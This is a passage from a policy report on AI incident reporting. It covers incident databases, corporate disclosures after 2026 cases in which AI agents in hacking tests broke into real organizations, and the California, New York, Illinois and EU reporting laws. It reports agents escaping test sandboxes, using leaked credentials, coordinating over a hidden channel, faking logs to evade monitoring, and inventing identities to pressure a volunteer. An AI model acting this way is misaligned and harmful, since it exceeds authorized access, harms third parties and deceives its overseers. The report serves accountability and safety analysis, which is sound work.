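AIID added 148 entries from May to July 2026, 37% more than the 108 listed in Atherton's earlier roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 were about Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed stories about fake videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Other new entries described events from as far back as 2020. These figures don't show that AI caused more harm in the summer than in the winter.

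The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm reaches the database. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans turned to chatbots for support about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
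| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds and the share of conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half. Someone who saw only the database might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The conversation estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

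One of the 12 entries for 2025 was based on an OpenAI statement about users who showed signs of suicidal planning. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, and its figure for this one was very high. This entry and one other accounted for nearly all of the increase from two recorded harms in 2024 to at least 10,000 in 2025. The estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published data on how often users showed these signs and how well its models responded. A company that measures a problem and publishes the result can therefore look far worse than one that doesn't measure it.

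Editors also struggle to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, use the example of a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. The scandal could count as one incident or thousands. AIID has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake.

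Trout and colleagues point out that growing public interest in AI can also raise the count. They suspect this effect is outweighed by journalists losing interest in failures as AI becomes routine, in which case the number of entries could fall while harm rose. The OECD monitor's web page notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but this is no better as a measure of safety, because the share also falls whenever journalists write more about AI stock prices.

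### Five explanations for the silence

Companies might seldom report their own AI incidents because they fear blame, have no legal duty to report, gain nothing from it, don't know what counts as an incident, or haven't noticed that anything went wrong. The databases provide some evidence against the last two explanations, but only for incidents that are already public.

Richards and colleagues found only five official statements in the whole database. Unclear definitions and failure to notice can't explain most of that silence, because a company knows about a failure once it is in the news, and a carmaker can't be in much doubt that it was an incident when its car killed somebody. The real number of statements is probably higher, since editors began tagging them only in 2023 and could have missed some, but they would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

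Both explanations could still account for much of the silence about failures that never became public, but the databases can't show how much because they don't include failures that nobody has noticed.

The other three explanations all predict that a company will say nothing about a failure it knows about, so it is hard to distinguish between them using the databases. No law requires companies to report to AIID or AIAAIC, and the few AI laws that require reports generally have companies send them to governments, which don't have to publish them. Agarwal and Nene found that neither database offers any incentive to report, whereas pilots who reported to NASA could have their punishment waived. The companies that did make official statements could hardly have denied what had happened. Companies afraid of blame would behave this way, but so would companies that saw no point in making a statement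 until press coverage forced them to.

SEC filings provide a little more evidence, because companies must disclose risks that could matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident, either before it happened or in their next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. We would expect the opposite if companies simply hid whatever might cost them money. The legal duty to disclose is a likely reason for the difference, since it applies to risks that threaten a company's finances.

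But a general warning that AI may fail is much easier to write than an admission that it has failed, and the warning may even protect the company if shareholders later sue. When a company's filing had already mentioned the relevant type of risk, the company left that passage unchanged after the incident in 45% of cases. A legal duty can evidently make companies warn investors without making them candid about particular failures.

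Researchers would need to compare the same companies before and after a change in the penalties for reporting to find out how much fear affects what they report. The Danish and American aviation figures provide this comparison for individuals.

### Is a public listing a punishment?

A company listed in one of these databases may suffer the reputational damage described earlier and lose customers or investors. The incident is usually public already, but a database makes it easier to find years later and puts it beside the company's other failures.

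AIID seems to have become more willing to single out companies. In 2020 its incidents had no titles, partly because McGregor thought the companies and nonprofits involved would struggle to agree on them. Titles now routinely name the company or its product, qualified by words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly."

The AI Incident Database (AIID) followed the model of the National Transportation Safety Board's database, which identifies the airline, rather than NASA's reporting system, which removes the names of both the pilot and the airline. A developer that wants to warn others about a near miss without being named would need something more like NASA's system.

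Defenders of public listing can reply that exposure is the purpose. McGregor argued that once someone has listed and shared bad outcomes, companies can no longer "proceed in ignorance of harms." An engineer can also use an entry to persuade a manager that a safeguard is worth paying for. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure changes behavior. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and some AI developers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after independent auditors published them. Victims also have an interest in a record that the company can't edit.

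The mine operators had to disclose their records and the auditors were independent, so neither case depended on a company voluntarily reporting its own problems. Nobody has measured whether the prospect of being listed in an incident database makes AI companies less candid. If it does, the number of entries might not fall at all, because so few of them come from the companies themselves.

### Reports from outsiders

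One way to rely less on scarce self-reports is to let anyone report. FLARE-AI, an open-source system released in July 2026, does this for flaws and incidents in general-purpose AI systems. A flaw might be a trick that makes a chatbot reveal private data, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the system after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. In their paper, *FLARE-AI*, they found that researchers often didn't know what to report or where to send it, and that organizations receiving reports rarely passed them on.

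The same trick often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who wants to warn all of them may spend a day or more filling in forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, software that lets the researcher file a single report instead, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The software suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher makes the final choice. At its release the system was a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly.

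Outsiders can report flaws through FLARE-AI before anyone is hurt, so it could supply some of the near misses that news-based databases lack. It could also make developers more candid, because they have less to gain from trying to hide a flaw when they know a researcher may report it to a dozen organizations.

But outsiders can test only the systems they have access to. They could not have seen the model that submitted real visa applications during Anthropic's internal testing, although the State Department might have noticed the forms. Even when outsiders can show that a model misbehaves, they may not be able to explain why, because the developer holds the training data and logs.

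Researchers who probe these systems may also fear punishment through legal action by the developer. Zhu and colleagues had earlier argued that the law should protect those who probe them in good faith.

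## How AI companies have disclosed failures, and what followed

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

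When Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day, nobody mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on a video to show it. A bad internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, also left out the dragging.

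The law firm found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and said executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that wrongly accused Cruise of causing the first collision. Fear of being blamed for that collision seems to have made the company less candid about the part of the accident that was its fault.

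| Who acted | Reason | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | A false report to a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |

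The three fines total about $2.1 million, all for the omission. No regulator fined Cruise for the crash itself, though the company reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm than the fines. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

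Other companies can't tell from this case whether a full account would have let Cruise keep its permits, because the Department of Motor Vehicles also considered the cars unsafe. But leaving out the dragging was a very bad risk, since the car's cameras had recorded it and regulators could ask for the video. A company that weighed the consequences as in the earlier disclosure model would have told regulators everything, so companies evidently don't always make that calculation.

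### Four disclosures in three weeks

The first of the AI disclosures of summer 2026 came from a victim, Hugging Face, which detected a break-in with its own monitoring and announced it within days, on July 16. The company reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, explained which part of its systems had been weak, and said it was still checking whether customers' data was safe.

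On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack, run with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models had got out of the sealed test environment onto the internet and were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident very quickly after it received a security alert. The alert reached its staff on July 19, they connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company told both Hugging Face and the public on July 21. But an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages in late May, eight weeks before the disclosure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this behavior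 was. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it now thinks would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests.

None of this was in the July 21 announcement, which credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That was accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and the people who wrote the announcement may not have known about the warnings in May.

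Even if OpenAI had kept quiet, an outside investigator might well have eventually traced the intrusion to the company. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI's models had left traces on several public websites. OpenAI's executives couldn't count on the company remaining unidentified.

OpenAI released a fuller account slowly and under pressure. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that Helen Toner, who runs the research center CSET, wanted OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it." When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). One contained important new information. The models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services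 during the same episode, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI published its full technical report in August, on the same day as an independent one by METR and Redwood Research.

Anthropic's disclosure is more relevant to the argument about blame, because nobody had accused the company of anything. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April. The company notified the victims on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

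Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If they had missed it for up to three months, there was a fair chance they would never have found out. In the most serious case, models had obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of one organization's data.

Anthropic didn't name the victims, and a spokesperson declined to when asked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). It also held back most of the transcripts, saying this was to protect the organizations affected. That is a good reason, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of how its models had behaved until someone independent could check. Anthropic was in talks with METR about a review.

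The immediate cause of the incidents was a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Citing a "blameless postmortem culture," the software engineers' version of just culture, Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But in the same post it listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic, and described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Alignment is a model's tendency to do what its developers intend.

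A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more critical of the company. It still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also acknowledged that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments.

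The fourth disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They stopped the tests within about an hour and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

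AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) came out a week later, on August 4. The institute criticized its own decisions, including giving the agents open internet access and relying on general security monitoring instead of watching the tests as they ran. It found no resulting harm. The proposed code was public, so outsiders had already seen part of what happened, but the fake identities would have made it hard for them to connect the code to a British government test.

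AISI's openness is weak evidence of how companies will behave, because AISI exists to find and publicize dangerous behavior in AI models, it doesn't sell them, and most of the embarrassment fell on Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test that Irregular ran, a case that closely resembled one of Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta had also made a disclosure by August 10.

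### What came out later

In September it became clear that the disclosure had left out a lot. As of August, the case had looked like a success for voluntary disclosure.

In May, RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, suspended new registrations during what its staff called a major malicious attack. On September 12, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Many of the malicious packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the attack used tricks similar to those in an earlier attack on disused wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed was its own. Three days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was looking into the researchers' findings.

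The researchers wrote that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, pointed out that if this was true, either OpenAI still couldn't find such an attack in its own records two months after the Hugging Face incident, or it had found the attack and decided to say nothing. Only the second would be a failure of candor, and it is not clear which explanation is right. In either case, outsiders traced the attack to OpenAI from the evidence it left behind, though it took them four months.

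The Australian case is worse for OpenAI because the company did know about the breaches. Its models had entered Australian government websites without permission in June. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the authorities in September, through a general email address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made them public on September 23. One involved a website for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents didn't access individual medical records, but Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said that officials had learned of it almost three months after it happened.

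Five days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which acknowledged both the breaches and the poor response, described changes, and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defenses. That covers most of what researchers on medical apologies recommend, but an apology that follows exposure is a weaker sign of candor than one that comes before it. On October 6 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, still had to answer to Australian lawmakers and conceded that OpenAI had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

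The table compares the five cases. The third column measures time from when the organization whose tests were involved recognized that something had gone wrong.

| Case | Who detected it | Time until the public knew | Would outsiders have found out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 days after OpenAI's alert | Probably; the victim was already investigating |
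| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic | 6 days | Quite possibly not |
| AISI's tests | AISI | 7 days | In part; some of the activity was public |
| OpenAI and Australia | OpenAI | Several weeks; the government announced it | Unclear |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | RubyGems saw the attack; researchers traced it to OpenAI | Unknown | Yes, and they did |

Many more cases may never reach the public. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that, according to sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of possible incidents. These included attempts to get around safeguards, escape from test environments and avoid monitoring.

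That number is easy to misread because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies, so many would count as hazards or near misses. Developers also run so many tests that a small percentage can turn into an alarming total. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of tests that it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, though the rate wouldn't apply to ordinary tasks.

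Anthropic volunteered the 1.5% rate in a technical document it publishes with each major model, while the total came from unnamed sources talking to a journalist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." A company with tens of thousands of transcripts to check can be slow to disclose an incident without trying to hide it.

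### Politicians and lawsuits

The disclosures angered many people. By August 10, lawmakers from both US parties and state law enforcement officials were calling for more scrutiny and regulation of AI companies. More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, responded by backing SAFE, a plan under which members would disclose certain failures of their AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

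Hugging Face, which had the most reason for anger, was comparatively forgiving. The Record reported that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he believed there had been "no malicious intent." He then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it special access to its models for defensive work. Supporters of apology and repair recommend steps like these, and they may have helped to keep relations friendly. But the two companies also had business reasons to get along, so it's hard to know how much the repair helped.

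Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on September 29. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, and LASST isn't asking for damages. LASST argues that OpenAI violated California's law against unauthorized computer access, and that this was also an unlawful and unfair business practice. To show that it has a right to sue, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to dealing with the hack.

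According to Lotz, LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, causing anyone else to do so, or engaging in unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The complaint cites AB 316, the California law that stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI called the hack serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

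LASST's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosure against it. It quotes the company's description of the test, including that it ran without the usual safeguards. LASST also says that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, details that outsiders would struggle to establish without the developer's help. A lawyer advising another AI company could reasonably cite this case and recommend a shorter report.

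On November 12 four advocacy groups filed a much broader suit. They want to halt further development by five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The opening paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that were already public, including Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. LASST's Tyler Whitmer is one of the lawyers.

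The five incidents in that paragraph all involved OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but the suit also names Google, Meta and SpaceX, so keeping quiet wouldn't necessarily have protected a company from it. If plaintiffs sue the whole industry, each company has less to gain from silence, although the companies that disclosed the most have still given the plaintiffs the most material.

No court appears to have ruled on either case by early December 2026. A quick dismissal would make disclosing failures look less risky, while an injunction that relied heavily on OpenAI's August report would probably make lawyers at every AI company more cautious about disclosure.

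### Did anger keep anyone quiet?

AI companies disclosed more in July 2026 when the public was angry, although the simplest version of the chilling argument implies they would disclose less. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement, published its findings while critics were still attacking OpenAI, and encouraged other developers to search their own records. Companies that mainly feared blame could have chosen not to search.

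OpenAI's first disclosure is much weaker evidence against the idea that public demand for punishment discourages reporting, because the victim had already gone public. It fits the accountability side's argument that companies disclose failures when they expect to be caught. Anthropic's disclosure fits that argument less well, because the victims hadn't noticed anything.

But Anthropic had other reasons to come forward. OpenAI had just admitted to something more alarming, so Anthropic could expect milder criticism than if it had gone first, and it could present itself as the company that had checked its records without having been caught first. In terms of the earlier model, disclosure had become less harmful to Anthropic and its benefit, B, had grown. The incidents would also have been hard to keep secret, because Irregular knew about them and the victims would too once Anthropic had warned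 them, which it needed to do so that they could secure their systems.

The Australian case suggests the opposite. OpenAI found those breaches in August, after seeing how people reacted to the Hugging Face attack, and took weeks to tell the government. The delay is consistent with anger making the company reluctant, but also with an overloaded company that had no contact in the Australian government and far too many records to review. Sending the news to a general email address suggests disorganization and little urgency more than secrecy, since a company determined to hide the breaches wouldn't have written at all.

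OpenAI's and Anthropic's later accounts of the July incidents were longer and more self-critical than their first ones, possibly because the companies had learned more, because outsiders were checking their work, or because critics had complained about the gaps. Companies also kept reporting after LASST sued. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and the visa filings in October, the month after the suit. By then, however, the White House was telling developers to disclose every incident immediately, so pressure to report was rising along with the legal risk.

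There are too few cases to tell which of these explanations is right, and they involve very few organizations, all reacting to each other in the same few months. The sample is also biased, because the table leaves out any company that found an intrusion in July and kept it hidden. Anthropic's search covered only its hacking tests and apparently missed the visa filings that had begun in May, so even a company trying to be open could overlook incidents it hadn't thought to search for.

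Nobody was badly injured in the 2026 cases. Someone was in the Cruise case, and the company left the worst part out of its disclosure. Cruise is a single example from another industry, and its management was unusually defensive, but the case is a reason not to assume that AI developers would be as forthcoming after a death as they were after a break-in.

A better test would compare what developers find internally with what they report, before and after the lawsuits of autumn 2026. This would require someone independent to have access to their logs. Anthropic and OpenAI made their July disclosures before the first publicly known lawsuit against a developer over a rogue agent. They now know that plaintiffs will quote their reports in court, so their 2027 disclosures will be better evidence of how legal risk affects reporting.

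## What AI reporting laws and schemes protect and penalize

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from January 1, 2027, and the EU has its own rules. These laws can punish developers for failing to report an incident but offer them little in return for reporting.

### What California counts as an incident

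The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
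- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures somebody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight.

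These thresholds are high. A rogue agent could steal $900 million from a bank without triggering the law, as long as nobody was hurt and it didn't deceive its developer. If a chatbot's bad advice killed one hospital patient, the developer would have to report the death only if it had lost control of the model. The hospital would have no duty under SB 53, because the law covers developers, not deployers.

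Only the deception category can include near misses. The San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed the bill's duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. A developer whose model is stolen therefore doesn't have to tell the state under this law until someone is hurt. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

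### Whether the 2026 intrusions qualified

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The later disclosures of intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models weren't covered either.

The incident clearly fell outside three of the four categories. OpenAI had lost control of its agents and they had carried out a cyberattack, but nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The agents were taking a hacking test, but it wasn't necessarily designed to make them fake logs. Whether the law applied could then depend on whether their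 behavior showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, a phrase the law doesn't define.

METR published its findings more than two weeks after Snow's testimony, so Snow may not have known about the logs. A spokesperson for Snow's office has since defended the narrow approach in general terms, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

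State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of the law, which it had once opposed. The request may be sincere, but a company also has less to lose when its competitors must disclose too than when it discloses more than they do.

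### What happens to a report in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law requires very little in the report. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, and updating the report when it learns more is optional, so a company can comply with the law without being candid.

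The public can't obtain the report through a records request. The state can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they don't have to consider whether sharing reports will discourage companies from filing them.

SB 53 contains no immunity for developers that report and no use restriction, which would let the state analyze a report for safety but stop anyone from using it in a prosecution or lawsuit. The law's closing provisions instead preserve all "rights or remedies under existing law". A victim's lawyer can't get the report with a records request but can ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy.

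A report can also expose a developer to a fine under SB 53 itself. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a report shows that a large developer did not follow its plan, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The same maximum applies to failing to report an incident or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

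The one concession to honest mistakes is that a false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This doesn't protect a developer that accurately reports its own failings.

The fine for silence may also be too small to matter much. In the first disclosure model described earlier, reporting is the cheaper choice when disclosure costs less than qH/(1 − q), where q is the chance of discovery and H is the penalty for concealment. If H is $1 million, the fine makes reporting worthwhile only in these cases:

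| Chance of discovery | Reporting is cheaper if disclosure costs less than |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | $333,000 |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 80% | $4 million |

A lawsuit or a lost contract could easily cost a large developer more than that. In practice, H would also include damage to the company's reputation and any action by other regulators. These did Cruise far more harm than its fines. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine for them for failing to report.

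Whistleblowers get more protection than companies do. A developer can't punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

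These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that late changes had weakened the bill's whistleblower protections and several other parts of it.

### Has anyone filed a report?

Nobody outside the California government seems to know how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

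Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed and details combined. A total of zero could mean that no incident met the threshold or that companies failed to report those that did.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. But GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned about the 2026 intrusions other than through SB 53.

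### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories of incident as California's law, so the Hugging Face intrusion would have raised the same problem in New York.

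The biggest difference between the New York and California laws is the deadline. New York requires a developer to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, and a company might say it hasn't discovered one until it finishes investigating. New York's law leaves less room for that argument, but neither law starts the deadline for a company that never looked at its logs.

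Under New York's law, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

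Victims can't sue a developer for violating the RAISE Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. Like California's law, the RAISE Act provides no immunity and doesn't restrict how incident reports can be used. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This makes it easier for developers to shift blame than in California, where AB 316 rules out the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

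The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An engineer who discloses an unreported incident would therefore get no new protection under the act.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law protects whistleblowers and is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the fines are the same as New York's and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

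In Illinois, a developer has to send its report directly to the office that can fine it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed safety-critical industries, recommend separate systems for learning and accountability, so they would probably see this as a mistake. But if only the emergency agency received the reports, it might not notice evidence of a serious violation or pass it on.

The annual audits, which start in 2028, could help Illinois discover what companies leave out. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. But the audits in that version check whether a developer follows its safety plan and the rules on publishing it, and the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the bill. The safety plan must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical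 safety incidents, so an auditor might still find one that the company should have reported.

From 2027, a developer that hid an incident covered by all three state laws could face up to $3 million in fines for first violations. If the chance of discovery were 25%, those fines would make reporting financially worthwhile when disclosure cost less than $1 million.

### The EU

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, hundreds of times more than the fines in the American laws.

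The Act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The threshold is much lower than California's $1 billion or 50 people, but harm still has to occur. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

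OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. This appears to be the only public evidence that a developer used an official AI reporting channel for any of the 2026 intrusions. EU law may not have required the report, since a company can notify the authorities as a precaution. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other.

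### The industry's own draft

On August 4, 2026, technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, published a draft plan to collect many of the reports that the laws leave out. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), introduced in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), would gather confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

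Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it isn't authorized. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios, members would have to report an incident even if the model mistook a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's three intrusions would therefore have qualified, even though the company had told its models they were offline.

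The draft sets several deadlines:

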